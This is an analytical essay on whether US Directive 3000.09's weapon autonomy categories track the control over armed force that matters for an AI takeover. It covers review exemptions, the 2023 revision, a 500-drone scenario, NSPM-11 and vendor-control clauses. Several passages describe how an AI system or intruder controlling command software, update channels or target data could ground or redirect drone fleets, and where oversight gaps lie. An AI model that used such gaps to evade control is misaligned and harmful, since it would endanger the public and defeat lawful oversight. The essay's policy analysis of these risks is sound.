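# Do US Weapon Autonomy Categories Track the Control That Matters for an AI Takeover?

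## The three US categories and what a takeover would require

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 governs how the US military develops, tests and uses weapons that can carry out part or all of an attack on their own. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on November 21, 2012. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Michael Horowitz, who worked in the office that later rewrote the directive, calls the 2012 version the world's first policy on the subject. Pentagon directives come up for review every ten years, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on January 25, 2023. The department has since taken "Department of War" as a second name, and in June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered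 another update of the directive. The definitions below come from the 2023 text.

A directive of this kind is an internal order, not a statute. It binds the armed services, the combatant commands and the defence agencies. It bans no type of weapon, but some weapons need senior review, which means approval from top Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding. Whether a weapon needs this review depends largely on what the human operator does in an engagement, meaning a single use of force by a weapon against a target. The drafters' stated aim is to make failures that could lead to unintended engagements less likely and less harmful. They did not set out to settle whether the same sorting also ranks weapons by how much control of them would help an AI system, or people using one, to seize power.

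### How the directive sorts weapons

In an attack with a guided weapon, a person or a machine finds a possible target, identifies and tracks it, chooses to strike it, fires, and guides the weapon to it. Software can take over most of these steps without changing the weapon's category. The category depends on target selection, which the Department of Defense defines as the identification of an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement.

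If the operator keeps that step, the weapon is semi-autonomous. Once active, it should engage only the targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The software may still search for candidates, track and identify them, point them out to the operator, determine when to fire and steer the munition to impact. The AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, is an example. A pilot picks an aircraft and fires, and the missile steers itself to the target. The glossary lists "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, and even a missile that locks on only after launch can qualify, but the crew's procedures must maximize the likelihood that the only targets in the seeker's view when it switches on are the ones the operator chose.

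The operator can select a "specific target group" instead of choosing targets one at a time. The group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flight of aircraft, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a given model. This rule can be hard to apply in the field. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether it is still attacking the group that the commander selected.

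An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" after activation. The standard example is an old one, the Harpy, a loitering munition from Israel Aerospace Industries that Gregory Allen describes in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A loitering munition is a drone that waits in the air over an area and then destroys itself in striking a target. In its autonomous mode, the Harpy can circle for up to nine hours. When it detects emissions that match an onboard library of enemy radars, it homes in on the source and attacks. The people who launch it choose an area and a kind of emitter but not a particular radar, and the glossary does not count a kind of target as a specific target group. The directive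 does not govern an Israeli weapon in Israeli hands, but the Harpy fits the definition, and Allen notes that the manufacturer openly acknowledges it as an autonomous weapon.

Operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems are autonomous weapons designed to let an operator step in and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon has failed. The 2012 version of the directive called them "human-supervised", which the 2023 version changed to "operator-supervised". The usual example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected ships from missiles and aircraft since 1980. As Horowitz describes it, a sailor normally controls the gun directly. When more threats come in than a person can follow, the operator switches on an automatic mode, and the gun engages them faster than any human could. Horowitz treats the Phalanx as an autonomous weapon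 that is exempt from senior review because it is purely defensive. Among autonomous weapons that use lethal force, the directive reserves that exemption for operator-supervised ones, so his account implies that the gun is operator-supervised.

The directive has two classes of weapon, semi-autonomous and autonomous, and operator-supervised weapons are a subclass of the second. The glossary entry for autonomous systems expressly includes them because they too can select and engage targets with no further input once active. The other autonomous weapons have no official name of their own, and many writers use "autonomous" for them alone, so it is often unclear whether a sentence about "autonomous weapons" covers operator-supervised ones such as the Phalanx.

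The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the definitions rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on technical sophistication. The Harpy counts as autonomous even though it dates from the early 1990s and runs on conventional software. A new missile with a machine-learning seeker could still be semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets the pilot selected. CSIS cites an official who wanted the Pentagon to use AI to optimise the flight of hypersonic missiles, and Allen points out that autonomy in guidance and navigation does not affect a weapon's category.

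A weapon's category depends partly on how the military intends to use it. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do, but a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended" to engage only selected targets. A weapon with both modes counts as autonomous for the purposes of senior review, but one that the military intends to use only in a semi-autonomous way does not need that review, even if its software could do more. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by Anduril, a US arms company, can recognise and track targets by themselves, and the company has marketed them as having an operator who supervises and can intervene. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. The first description makes the Altius an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and the second makes the same hardware a semi-autonomous one.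 Commanders who wanted to switch such a drone from semi-autonomous to operator-supervised autonomous use would need specific approval, unless one of the directive's exemptions covered the new use.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most people outside the Pentagon discuss these weapons in different terms. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, came out two days before the first directive and classified robotic weapons by the human's place in a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon can deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and fires while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it selects targets and fires without any human input or interaction.

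The usual mapping, which the Congressional Research Service follows, pairs "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones, and "out of the loop" with autonomous ones. It works as a rough guide, but it makes operator-supervised weapons look like a separate category when they are a subclass of autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted within months of the first directive that the official term "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons with a human on the loop as well as weapons with a human out of it. The organisation also doubted that "on the loop" always meant much. It used "fully autonomous weapons" for all out-of-the-loop weapons and for those whose human supervisor has so little real influence that they are effectively out of the loop.

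The 2023 directive does not contain the loop labels, and Horowitz writes that the omission was deliberate. He objects that "in the loop" suggests a person who watches over the weapon throughout, which is more than many ordinary weapons allow. An AIM-120 finds its own way to the target after it leaves the aircraft, yet it is usually classed as having a human in the loop. The directive requires both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", and a decision made before launch can meet that standard. The informal labels have misled even officers who work on these weapons. In 2021 a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that existing policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise each engagement. Allen, in the CSIS article, replies that no Pentagon policy requires this.

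The US category labels describe only what an operator can do during an engagement. They don't cover how many weapons one operator has or who supplies the information on the operator's screen.

### Takeover and the control that would help with one

A takeover happens when AI systems, or people using them, seize decisive power against the will of those who lawfully hold it. The AI systems might act against the people who are supposed to direct them, or people might give the orders, such as officers who mount a coup with machines that obey only them. Power is decisive when the lawful holders can no longer take it back by ordinary means. Writers disagree about how much armed force a takeover would need, and some of their scenarios begin with no weapons.

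Takeover-relevant control is control over armed force that would materially help its holder carry out a takeover or avoid being stopped. Someone who can keep loyal units from firing, or send them to the wrong place, has this kind of control even if they never attack anyone. The word "materially" usually excludes command of a single missile, which by itself would rarely decide who governs a country. An AI system or an intruder that can make weapons fire, or stop them from firing, has this control even without legal authority.

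Such control can grow well beyond a single weapon in two ways. One is aggregate leverage, the power a decision-maker gains by controlling many weapons at once. Anduril, for example, describes its drones as "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator", as quoted by Just Security. Current practice in Ukraine is far from this. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (July 2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande report that hitting a target there with one small drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides to strike. At that rate, fifty drones would need 150 to 300 people. If one operator could command all fifty, one person could do what now takes that many.

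Organisations, like software, can concentrate control of weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a plan to bring the US military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, with a first operating capability due by October 1, 2027. The command does not exist yet. Its approved mission is to integrate the forces and industry to build and sustain unmanned capabilities, which does not specify how many armed drones its commander would direct in combat.

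The other way is network-level leverage, which is power that comes from controlling what many weapons depend on, such as sensor data, target lists, communications, software updates or supply. The simplest case is the radio link. Bondar and Mande note in the CSIS paper that today's unmanned systems rely on a continuous link to a human operator, and that most of them fall out of the sky or drift off course when someone cuts it. Whoever controls the links of a large fleet can therefore ground it without commanding any of the drones. Control of sensor data is less visible, because someone who can alter what operators see can influence which targets they choose while the operators still make each choice.

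One system can give both aggregate leverage, which works through orders, and network-level leverage, which works through dependence. The obvious candidate is command software, meaning software that fuses sensor data, proposes or assigns targets, and directs many weapons or units. Bondar and Mande describe a layer of this kind that tracks and tasks hundreds or thousands of platforms at once, and they expect it eventually to make decisions across the whole chain from detection to strike. An AI system that ran such a layer, or a person with hidden access to it, could send orders to the weapons and also shape the information their human operators rely on.

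### What it would mean for the categories to track control

The categories track the control that matters for a takeover if weapons in a stricter category usually give more of that control, and if weapons that give equal amounts usually fall in the same category. Unless both conditions hold, an official can't learn much from a weapon's category about how useful the weapon would be in a takeover.

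Here, a stricter category is one that requires more approval. The least strict is semi-autonomous weapons, which need no senior review. Next are operator-supervised weapons, which are exempt from review when they defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks under the directive's terms. The strictest category is the remaining autonomous weapons, which must pass senior review if they use lethal force, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives it for urgent military need.

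The word "usually" allows for exceptions, so a single harmless weapon in the strictest category or a single dangerous one in the mildest would prove little. A pattern of such cases would be needed. Comparisons have to be rough because takeover-relevant control has no agreed unit, but they can rely partly on counts or estimates of how many weapons the controller commands, how much force those weapons carry, and how many people could still refuse an order or cut the controller off.

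The comparison also has to be between systems as forces use them. A drone that flies alone and the same drone in a team of fifty under one operator may share a category, but control of the team is worth more than control of the single aircraft, so the test has to account for the difference. Unarmed systems need a rule as well, because the directive leaves them uncategorised even when armed systems depend on them. If an uncategorised system gives its controller as much takeover-relevant control as a weapon in the strictest category, the pair counts as evidence against the claim that the categories track that control.

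## What the directive covers and what it leaves out

The 2023 directive has three stated purposes. It sets policy and assigns responsibilities for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, creates a working group to support reviews, and gives guidelines to minimise failures "that could lead to unintended engagements". Only the guidelines address a particular harm, the use of force against something a weapon's users did not mean to attack. Most of the definitions, tests and approvals in the rest of the text are meant to prevent that harm.

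### The engagement as the unit

The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force on people or things that "commanders or operators did not intend" to attack. The definition includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. It depends mainly on what the people in charge of the weapon intended, so it is unclear whether it covers an attack that a commander ordered as part of a takeover.

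The directive's glossary defines "failure" more broadly, as any loss of intended function, and the listed causes include coding errors, jamming, spoofing, cyber-attacks and enemy infiltration of the supply chain. A fleet of drones disabled by an intruder would count as a failure. But the glossary adds that minimising failure "means reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to acceptable levels". That requirement doesn't cover disabled weapons, because they engage nobody, although keeping loyal forces from firing could be very useful in a takeover. A separate rule that weapons must "function as anticipated" against adaptive adversaries does cover a weapon that will not fire, but the definition of failure still shows that the drafters had unintended engagements in mind.

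The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons also applies to single uses of force, because it depends on who selects the target or "specific target group". The 2012 text used that phrase without defining it, but the revised text defines it. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, calls the definition the most significant clarification in the revision (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023). The definition sets no maximum size, so an operator's single selection can cover every vessel in a large flotilla.

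The requirement that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" did not change in 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version explains what level is appropriate or who decides. The requirement concerns how designers build a weapon, and it protects the judgment of commanders and operators. It does not address how many such judgments one person can make in an hour, or what happens if the commander is the one trying to seize power.

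### What paragraph 1.1.b removes from view

The Department of Defense lists seven things to which the directive does not apply, starting with cyberspace capabilities. A program that breaks into computers on its own therefore has no category under the directive, even if those computers run an air-defence network. The directive requires cybersecurity for the weapons it covers, which includes defending them against such programs, but it leaves the programs themselves to other rules.

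The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, crewed or uncrewed, however autonomous they are. Scharre's example is an unarmed surveillance drone, and a drone that relays radio signals between armed aircraft would be another. Armed units depend on such platforms for data and communications, so the directive leaves out much of what gives network-level leverage. A platform comes under the directive if a service later arms it. Human Rights Watch suggests that the revised rules on modified weapons may answer an old complaint that the first armed drones escaped proper review because they had entered service as unarmed surveillance aircraft.

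The exclusions for unguided munitions, such as ordinary artillery shells, and manually guided munitions, such as wire-guided missiles, are easier to explain because a person aims both. A small attack drone that a pilot steers all the way into its target could count as a manually guided munition, which the directive excludes, or as a remotely operated armed platform, which it covers. The directive has no rule for deciding which it is. This matters for aggregate leverage if a force has thousands of such drones.

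Mines resemble autonomous weapons in that they go off with no operator present. The directive's exclusion of mines leaves out little that would help in a takeover, except perhaps minefields that someone can switch on and off remotely to close a road or a harbour. Unexploded ordnance, which the directive also excludes, gives nobody useful control.

The last item is "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". The Department of Defense's 2012 text did not include it, though the addition may only spell out what a policy on weapon systems already implied. The item excludes software that fuses sensor data, ranks targets or manages supplies, provided the software is not part of a weapon system. The directive contains no test for when software is part of a weapon system, and its glossary refers readers to the Pentagon's general dictionary for a definition of the term.

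Suppose that an AI program chose targets and sent them straight to armed drones. The program could not be the operator, because the glossary defines an operator as "a person". If the program and the drones together make up one weapon system, that system selects and engages targets without an operator and is clearly autonomous. If the program is a separate system, the drones neither select targets themselves nor receive them from an operator, so they are neither clearly autonomous nor clearly semi-autonomous. The directive therefore applies at least partly to an AI that commands weapons, but how far it applies depends on where officials draw the boundary of the system.

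As a Pentagon order, the directive also does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones, and Human Rights Watch points out that no government-wide policy covers autonomous weapons in law enforcement or border control. Horowitz, who then headed the Pentagon office that handles review requests, told journalists that the directive does not cover science and technology work either. That phase includes laboratory research, early prototypes and field experiments, according to the news site Breaking Defense. The Air Force's planned drone wingmen and the Navy's experimental uncrewed ships were still in it when the revision came out. Under the directive's glossary, however, a prototype counts as fielded once the military puts it to operational use.

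### Senior review, its exemptions and its waiver

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon that qualifies for no exemption, once before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the US military. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B in major programmes and after the preliminary design review in smaller ones.

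The Department of Defense gives the officials seven things to verify before development and seven more before fielding. The first list includes whether the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and whether test plans and a preliminary legal review exist. The second includes test results, training, cybersecurity and a full legal review. None of the fourteen items covers how many of the weapons the department will buy or how many one person will command. Reviewers could still raise those matters, since they have to consider the weapon's "concept of employment", meaning how the military plans to use it.

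The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from the review. One is a semi-autonomous weapon with no mode in which the department intends it to work as an autonomous weapon.

Operator-supervised weapons are exempt when they defend occupied bases or vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. They may attack only objects, not people. In 2023 the exemption grew to include "networked defense", in which the weapon can be away from the place it protects. On Scharre's reading, the 2012 rule had required such weapons to be near people who could shut them down by hand if they malfunctioned. The change matters for an AI takeover because a sailor standing beside a gun can cut its power even after an intruder has captured the network, while the operator of a distant gun may be able to reach it only through that network.

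A new exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Scharre notes that the military could now put an air-defence system such as the Navy's Aegis on an uncrewed ship without special approval. He also notes that this exemption does not include the condition about fast or massed attacks.

The remaining exemption covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The Department of Defense's 2012 text gave some forms of electronic attack as an example. A fleet of jammers that selected which radios to jam could therefore avoid senior review. Many drones need a radio link to their operator, so whoever controlled such a fleet would have some network-level leverage without the means to kill anyone.

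The Department of Defense requires a new review of an approved weapon when its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that they fall outside what officials approved. In *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, Kahn (2023) stresses that the rule also covers weapons that have been in service for years, if a modification gives them autonomous functions. This is a strength, because a software update can change a weapon's behaviour while its hardware stays the same. However, the list of changes that require a new review does not include the number of weapons bought. If a service buys 500 of an approved drone instead of 50, it needs a new review only if something on the list also changes, such as the drone's algorithms or its mission.

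Weapons developers often make the first judgment about whether a weapon is exempt. Since 2023, the directive has required acquisition guidance to mandate a written record of each exemption, which Scharre compares to adding a checkbox so that no weapon is missed. The working group advises on doubtful cases when a service asks, but it makes no decisions.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 text required the three approving officials to request a waiver together. Scharre reads the 2023 text as allowing any one of them to request it. The 2012 waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 text dropped that exception, so on its face a waiver can now remove the senior review's legal checks. A waiver does not affect the testing rules or the armed services' separate duty to conduct legal reviews of weapons they buy or modify.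 The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not define urgent need.

Outsiders know very little about how the review works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson said in March 2019 that the Pentagon had not yet required any weapon to undergo the review. In January 2023 an official told a briefing attended by Human Rights Watch that he could not comment on individual systems, which leaves open whether the Pentagon is conducting many reviews or none.

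### Provisions that reach beyond one engagement

Several parts of the directive deal with control of a weapon over its whole life, which suggests that the drafters considered more than single shots. Testing must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that arises when parts of a system interact in ways the designers did not plan. In the Department of Defense's 2012 text, the phrase covered only behaviour resulting from complex operating environments. The 2023 text drops that limit, so the phrase could now arguably cover an AI system that acts on aims nobody gave it.

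The Department of Defense also requires protection against tampering and cyber-attack that matches the potential consequences of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". This accounts for scale indirectly, since an intruder who captures software that controls 500 drones can do more harm than one who captures a single drone, so that software should have stronger protection. But the rule is about outsiders, and neither an officer with valid credentials nor an AI system that the Pentagon installed is obviously an unauthorised party.

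The directive requires engagements to stay within a timeframe and, since 2023, within a geographic area. If a weapon cannot keep to those limits, it must stop or get more input from an operator. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". These limits would shorten the time a fleet could operate after people lost control of it. They would do less to stop a commander from misusing the fleet, because they have to match "commander and operator intentions".

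After a weapon is fielded, the service that owns it must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. For weapons that go through senior review, the approving officials also verify that someone is monitoring changes in "data inputs". This is the closest the directive comes to addressing network-level leverage, since a corrupted feed of target data is a change in data inputs. But the check doesn't cover weapons that don't go through the review, including every purely semi-autonomous one.

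Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, require "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Neither rule gives this ability to anyone outside the weapon's own chain of command. Before fielding, reviewers must confirm that engineers can reprogram an autonomous weapon fast enough to correct bad behaviour. An intruder who captured a fast update channel could corrupt many drones at once, as quickly as engineers could use it to repair them.

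No provision of the directive limits how many weapons one operator, program or commander may direct. The glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system" and sets no ratio of operators to weapons. The directive also has no rule for deciding whether 500 drones under one program count as one weapon system or 500.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Observers disagree about how much the revision mattered. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Horowitz called it "not a major policy change", and the Pentagon's own news article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone), describes the core as unchanged. Klare (2023) writes in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* that the new version seems designed to ease such weapons into the arsenal. The edits partly support both views. The category definitions hardly changed,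 and the rules on area and modified weapons became stricter, but the exemptions and the waiver became looser. More edits may follow, because *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to issue an update.

The deletion that matters most for unmanned weapons, that of a 2012 rule on lost communications, has received little attention. The Department of Defense required semi-autonomous weapons on board unmanned platforms, or integrated with them, to be designed so that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" they would not select and engage on their own any targets that "have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". A drone that lost its link could finish an attack on a target its operator had already chosen, but it could not choose and attack a new one. The rule remained after the department made administrative changes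 to the text in 2017.

This rule does not appear in the 2023 version. The paragraph that replaced it exempts semi-autonomous weapons "without any modes of operation in which they are intended to function" autonomously. "Communications degradation" now appears only in the glossary, as one possible cause of failure. In his note on the new paragraph, Scharre discusses the clause on autonomous modes but does not mention the dropped rule.

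Part of the old protection remains. If designers give a drone a mode in which it picks its own targets after its link fails, the drone generally needs senior review because that mode counts as autonomous. The 2012 rule required designers to build the weapon so that it would not choose new targets after losing contact, whatever anyone intended, though senior officials could approve a weapon that broke the rule. The category now depends on intended modes, and general requirements for testing and robustness have to address any unintended software behavior. Cutting communications is one way to stop a fleet that has fallen into the wrong hands, and it works better if drones without a link cannot look for new targets.

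The revision also removed the phrase "loss of control". The Department of Defense had used "loss of control of the system" eleven times in 2012, and only three of those passages specified loss "to unauthorized parties". The other eight may have been shorthand for the same thing, but their wording also covered a weapon that nobody controlled. The 2023 text refers instead to interference by unauthorised parties. An official told the briefing that the drafters removed "control" for "technical accuracy", because the word had led to questions about how it differed from "judgment". Human Rights Watch replies that "control" was the right word because it covers both the mental decision and the physical ability to act on it. The physical ability matters more for a takeover, and the 2012 text named its loss as a harm separate from unintended engagements.

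In a smaller change, the Department of Defense redefined target selection in 2023, from the "determination" that a target is to be engaged (the 2012 wording) to the "identification" of a target for engagement. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may identify *potential* targets, but selection is reserved for the operator, so the new wording brings the two tasks closer together.

The directive used to define an unintended engagement as force "resulting in damage" to unintended persons or objects, and now defines it as force "against" them. Human Rights Watch worries that the change leaves out indirect harm, such as damage to infrastructure that civilians need, while the official at the briefing said the aim was to broaden the term. The worry seems overstated, because both versions include unacceptable collateral damage. Under either wording, the definition concerns the use of force.

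### Five hundred drones on the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. Suppose 500 armed drones share one control program and one operator. The operator sees an enemy tank formation on a screen, confirms that it is the one the commander wants destroyed, and approves it as the target. The program then divides the tanks among the drones, times each drone's strike, and guides the drones in.

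That formation is a specific target group, so the operator still chooses the target, and a semi-autonomous weapon may perform the program's tasks. One of the chart's questions is whether the department intends to use the weapon only as a semi-autonomous system. For these drones the answer is yes, if they engage only targets in the approved formation and the department plans no other mode for them. They then go through ordinary acquisition. They still need testing, a legal review, trained operators and a record of the exemption, but the directive doesn't require an under secretary to approve them.

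Suppose the operator instead gives the same 500 drones a class of target, such as any tank of a certain model inside a marked area during the next two hours. A model of tank is not a specific target group. The drones will select individual tanks themselves, so they are autonomous and their intended use is no longer only semi-autonomous. Assume that no earlier review covers this use. The chart's other questions are whether the weapon is an operator-supervised defence for crewed bases or platforms, an operator-supervised defence for uncrewed vehicles, or a weapon that applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. The answer to each is no, because the drones are attacking with explosives. If an operator watched the whole attack and could call it off, the group would be operator-supervised, but that would not exempt an attack from review.

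Three officials must therefore approve the drones before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives the requirement. If the military had already fielded the drones for use against named formations, commanders would need that approval before switching them to hunting a class of target.

The two cases have the same number of drones, and the explosives, operator and control program are also the same. An intruder who captured the program would gain the same 500 weapons in either case. If the software allowed it, the intruder could also ignore the targeting rule that put the two cases in different categories. A single drone with orders to hunt a class of target would need both reviews, while a group of 5,000 drones that attacked only formations an operator had approved would need neither.

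## Other US rules on who may command many weapons

Under Directive 3000.09, 5,000 drones can fall in the mildest category. A defender of the categories can reply that the directive was not written to prevent takeovers, and that the drones' category hardly matters as long as other rules limit who can direct them, alter their software or stop them. This reply depends on what those other rules contain, and several of them are new or unfinished.

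### The presidential memorandum and the missing update

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that ordered the latest update of Directive 3000.09. The update was due within 90 days, by September 3, and the memorandum calls for a review every year after that. The memorandum also gives the update an aim that the 2023 directive lacks, which is to ensure that the AI systems the military adopts "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". An AI that took orders from an outsider, or began to issue its own, would fail that standard even if every strike hit its intended target.

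The memorandum defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority and control "to accomplish a lawful objective". On a natural reading, software is not an individual and so cannot be part of the chain. An officer who ordered drones to seize the capital would also be outside the chain, because the objective is unlawful. But the definition provides no way to stop that officer, and it does not limit how many weapons one individual may direct.

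Two other definitions concern the AI itself. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". Both properties would help against an AI with aims of its own. But neither definition specifies whose objectives count or who does the monitoring, so an officer planning a coup would also want drones that scored highly on both.

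NSPM-11's standards apply to every AI technology that the national security agencies adopt. They partly fill two of the directive's gaps, because they cover command software that is not part of a weapon system and they cover the CIA. The memorandum also orders a separate policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, either of which could contain limits on command that outsiders can't see. The memorandum itself creates no right that anyone could enforce in court.

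The Pentagon may not follow such standards closely. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets, and published the results on October 14, 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Controllability as NSPM-11 defines it begins with monitoring. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. The Pentagon division that handles education on those tenets had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small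 sample of more than 300.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays, Nguyen and Horowitz welcome much of the memorandum. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change in it and approves of making commanders answer for how they use AI. But he sees a different weakness, which is that human accountability works only if the people who enforce it respect institutional checks and balances. In a takeover led by officials, those people would have stopped respecting them.

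The September deadline seems to have passed without a new directive. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from the week the 90 days ran out, still treated the update as unwritten. No updated text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest public one. Congress has meanwhile made one small addition, which AGORA lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an enacted provision on notification of waivers under the directive. It should make it harder for the deputy secretary to waive senior review quietly, but it doesn't affect weapons that never needed that review.

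### What the vendor clause takes away

The part of NSPM-11 that bears most directly on takeover grew out of a contract dispute. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, a US company whose models ran on the Pentagon's classified networks, refused to drop its contract's bans on using the models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. Anthropic challenged the designation and by October was seeking a rehearing before the full federal appeals court in Washington, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

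Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, writes in his half of the Nguyen and Horowitz piece that the fight raised the questions of who controls a deployed system and what the system may lawfully do. NSPM-11 resolves the first question in the government's favour. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or can materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

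A company that hosts a model or sends it updates can affect every system that runs on the model at the same time. Suppose the command software for a large drone fleet relied on one company's model. An employee, a hacker with the employee's password or an AI system inside the company could ground the fleet by cutting off access, or change how the software ranked targets. None of them would need a military post. The clause is aimed at this network-level leverage, whatever category the drones fall in. This partly supports the defender of the categories, because a US rule does address a kind of control that the categories miss.

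The same clause also removes a safeguard, because the company could no longer intervene on its own if a group of officers turned the fleet on the government or the model began to work against its operators. It would need federal approval, and in a coup the officials who give approval might be the plotters or their prisoners. Nguyen reads the memorandum's standard as requiring AI that is "severable the moment it goes wrong", but the people who would sever it are inside the government.

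It is unclear how much this reduces safety. The company may already have no access to a model that runs on isolated military servers, and nobody designed vendors' access as a defence against coups. There is also a good democratic argument for the clause, since a private firm that can switch off a country's weapons has a power that no voter gave it. The loss matters most if the government builds no other check outside the chain of command, and NSPM-11 doesn't require one.

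The clause names companies and adversaries but not the AI, and a contract cannot remove an aim or hidden loyalty that a model picked up in training. The testing that NSPM-11 also requires would have to detect it. The memorandum's preference for several competing vendors may also help, since a flaw in one company's model would be less likely to appear across the whole force. That benefit disappears if every model feeds the same command program.

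A Pentagon software instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026 protects the channel through which updates reach fielded systems. It treats AI-written code as unverified input and requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* also reports that teams must keep a record of the models they use. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, the department's components must treat their automated delivery pipelines as critical infrastructure, and authorise and monitor them accordingly. These provisions make it harder for an AI to rewrite a fleet's software unnoticed, but they offer less protection against a malicious developer who has the authority to approve changes.

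### Targeting doctrine and the human who monitors

Joint targeting is the process by which the armed forces decide what to fire at. It produces target lists that many units work from, so whoever shapes the process influences many weapons without commanding any. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine for joint targeting without announcing it. Bloomberg, which reviewed the unpublished document, reported in June that a new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. The chapter envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

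After the shift, strikes go ahead unless the person monitoring the AI intervenes. An inattentive or overloaded staff, which would have produced no strikes when a person had to initiate them, now lets them proceed. A few people can therefore preside over far more targets than they could have chosen themselves, which is the condition for aggregate leverage.

But the chapter is about the future and does not authorise any weapon. Bloomberg also reported that the document warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas.

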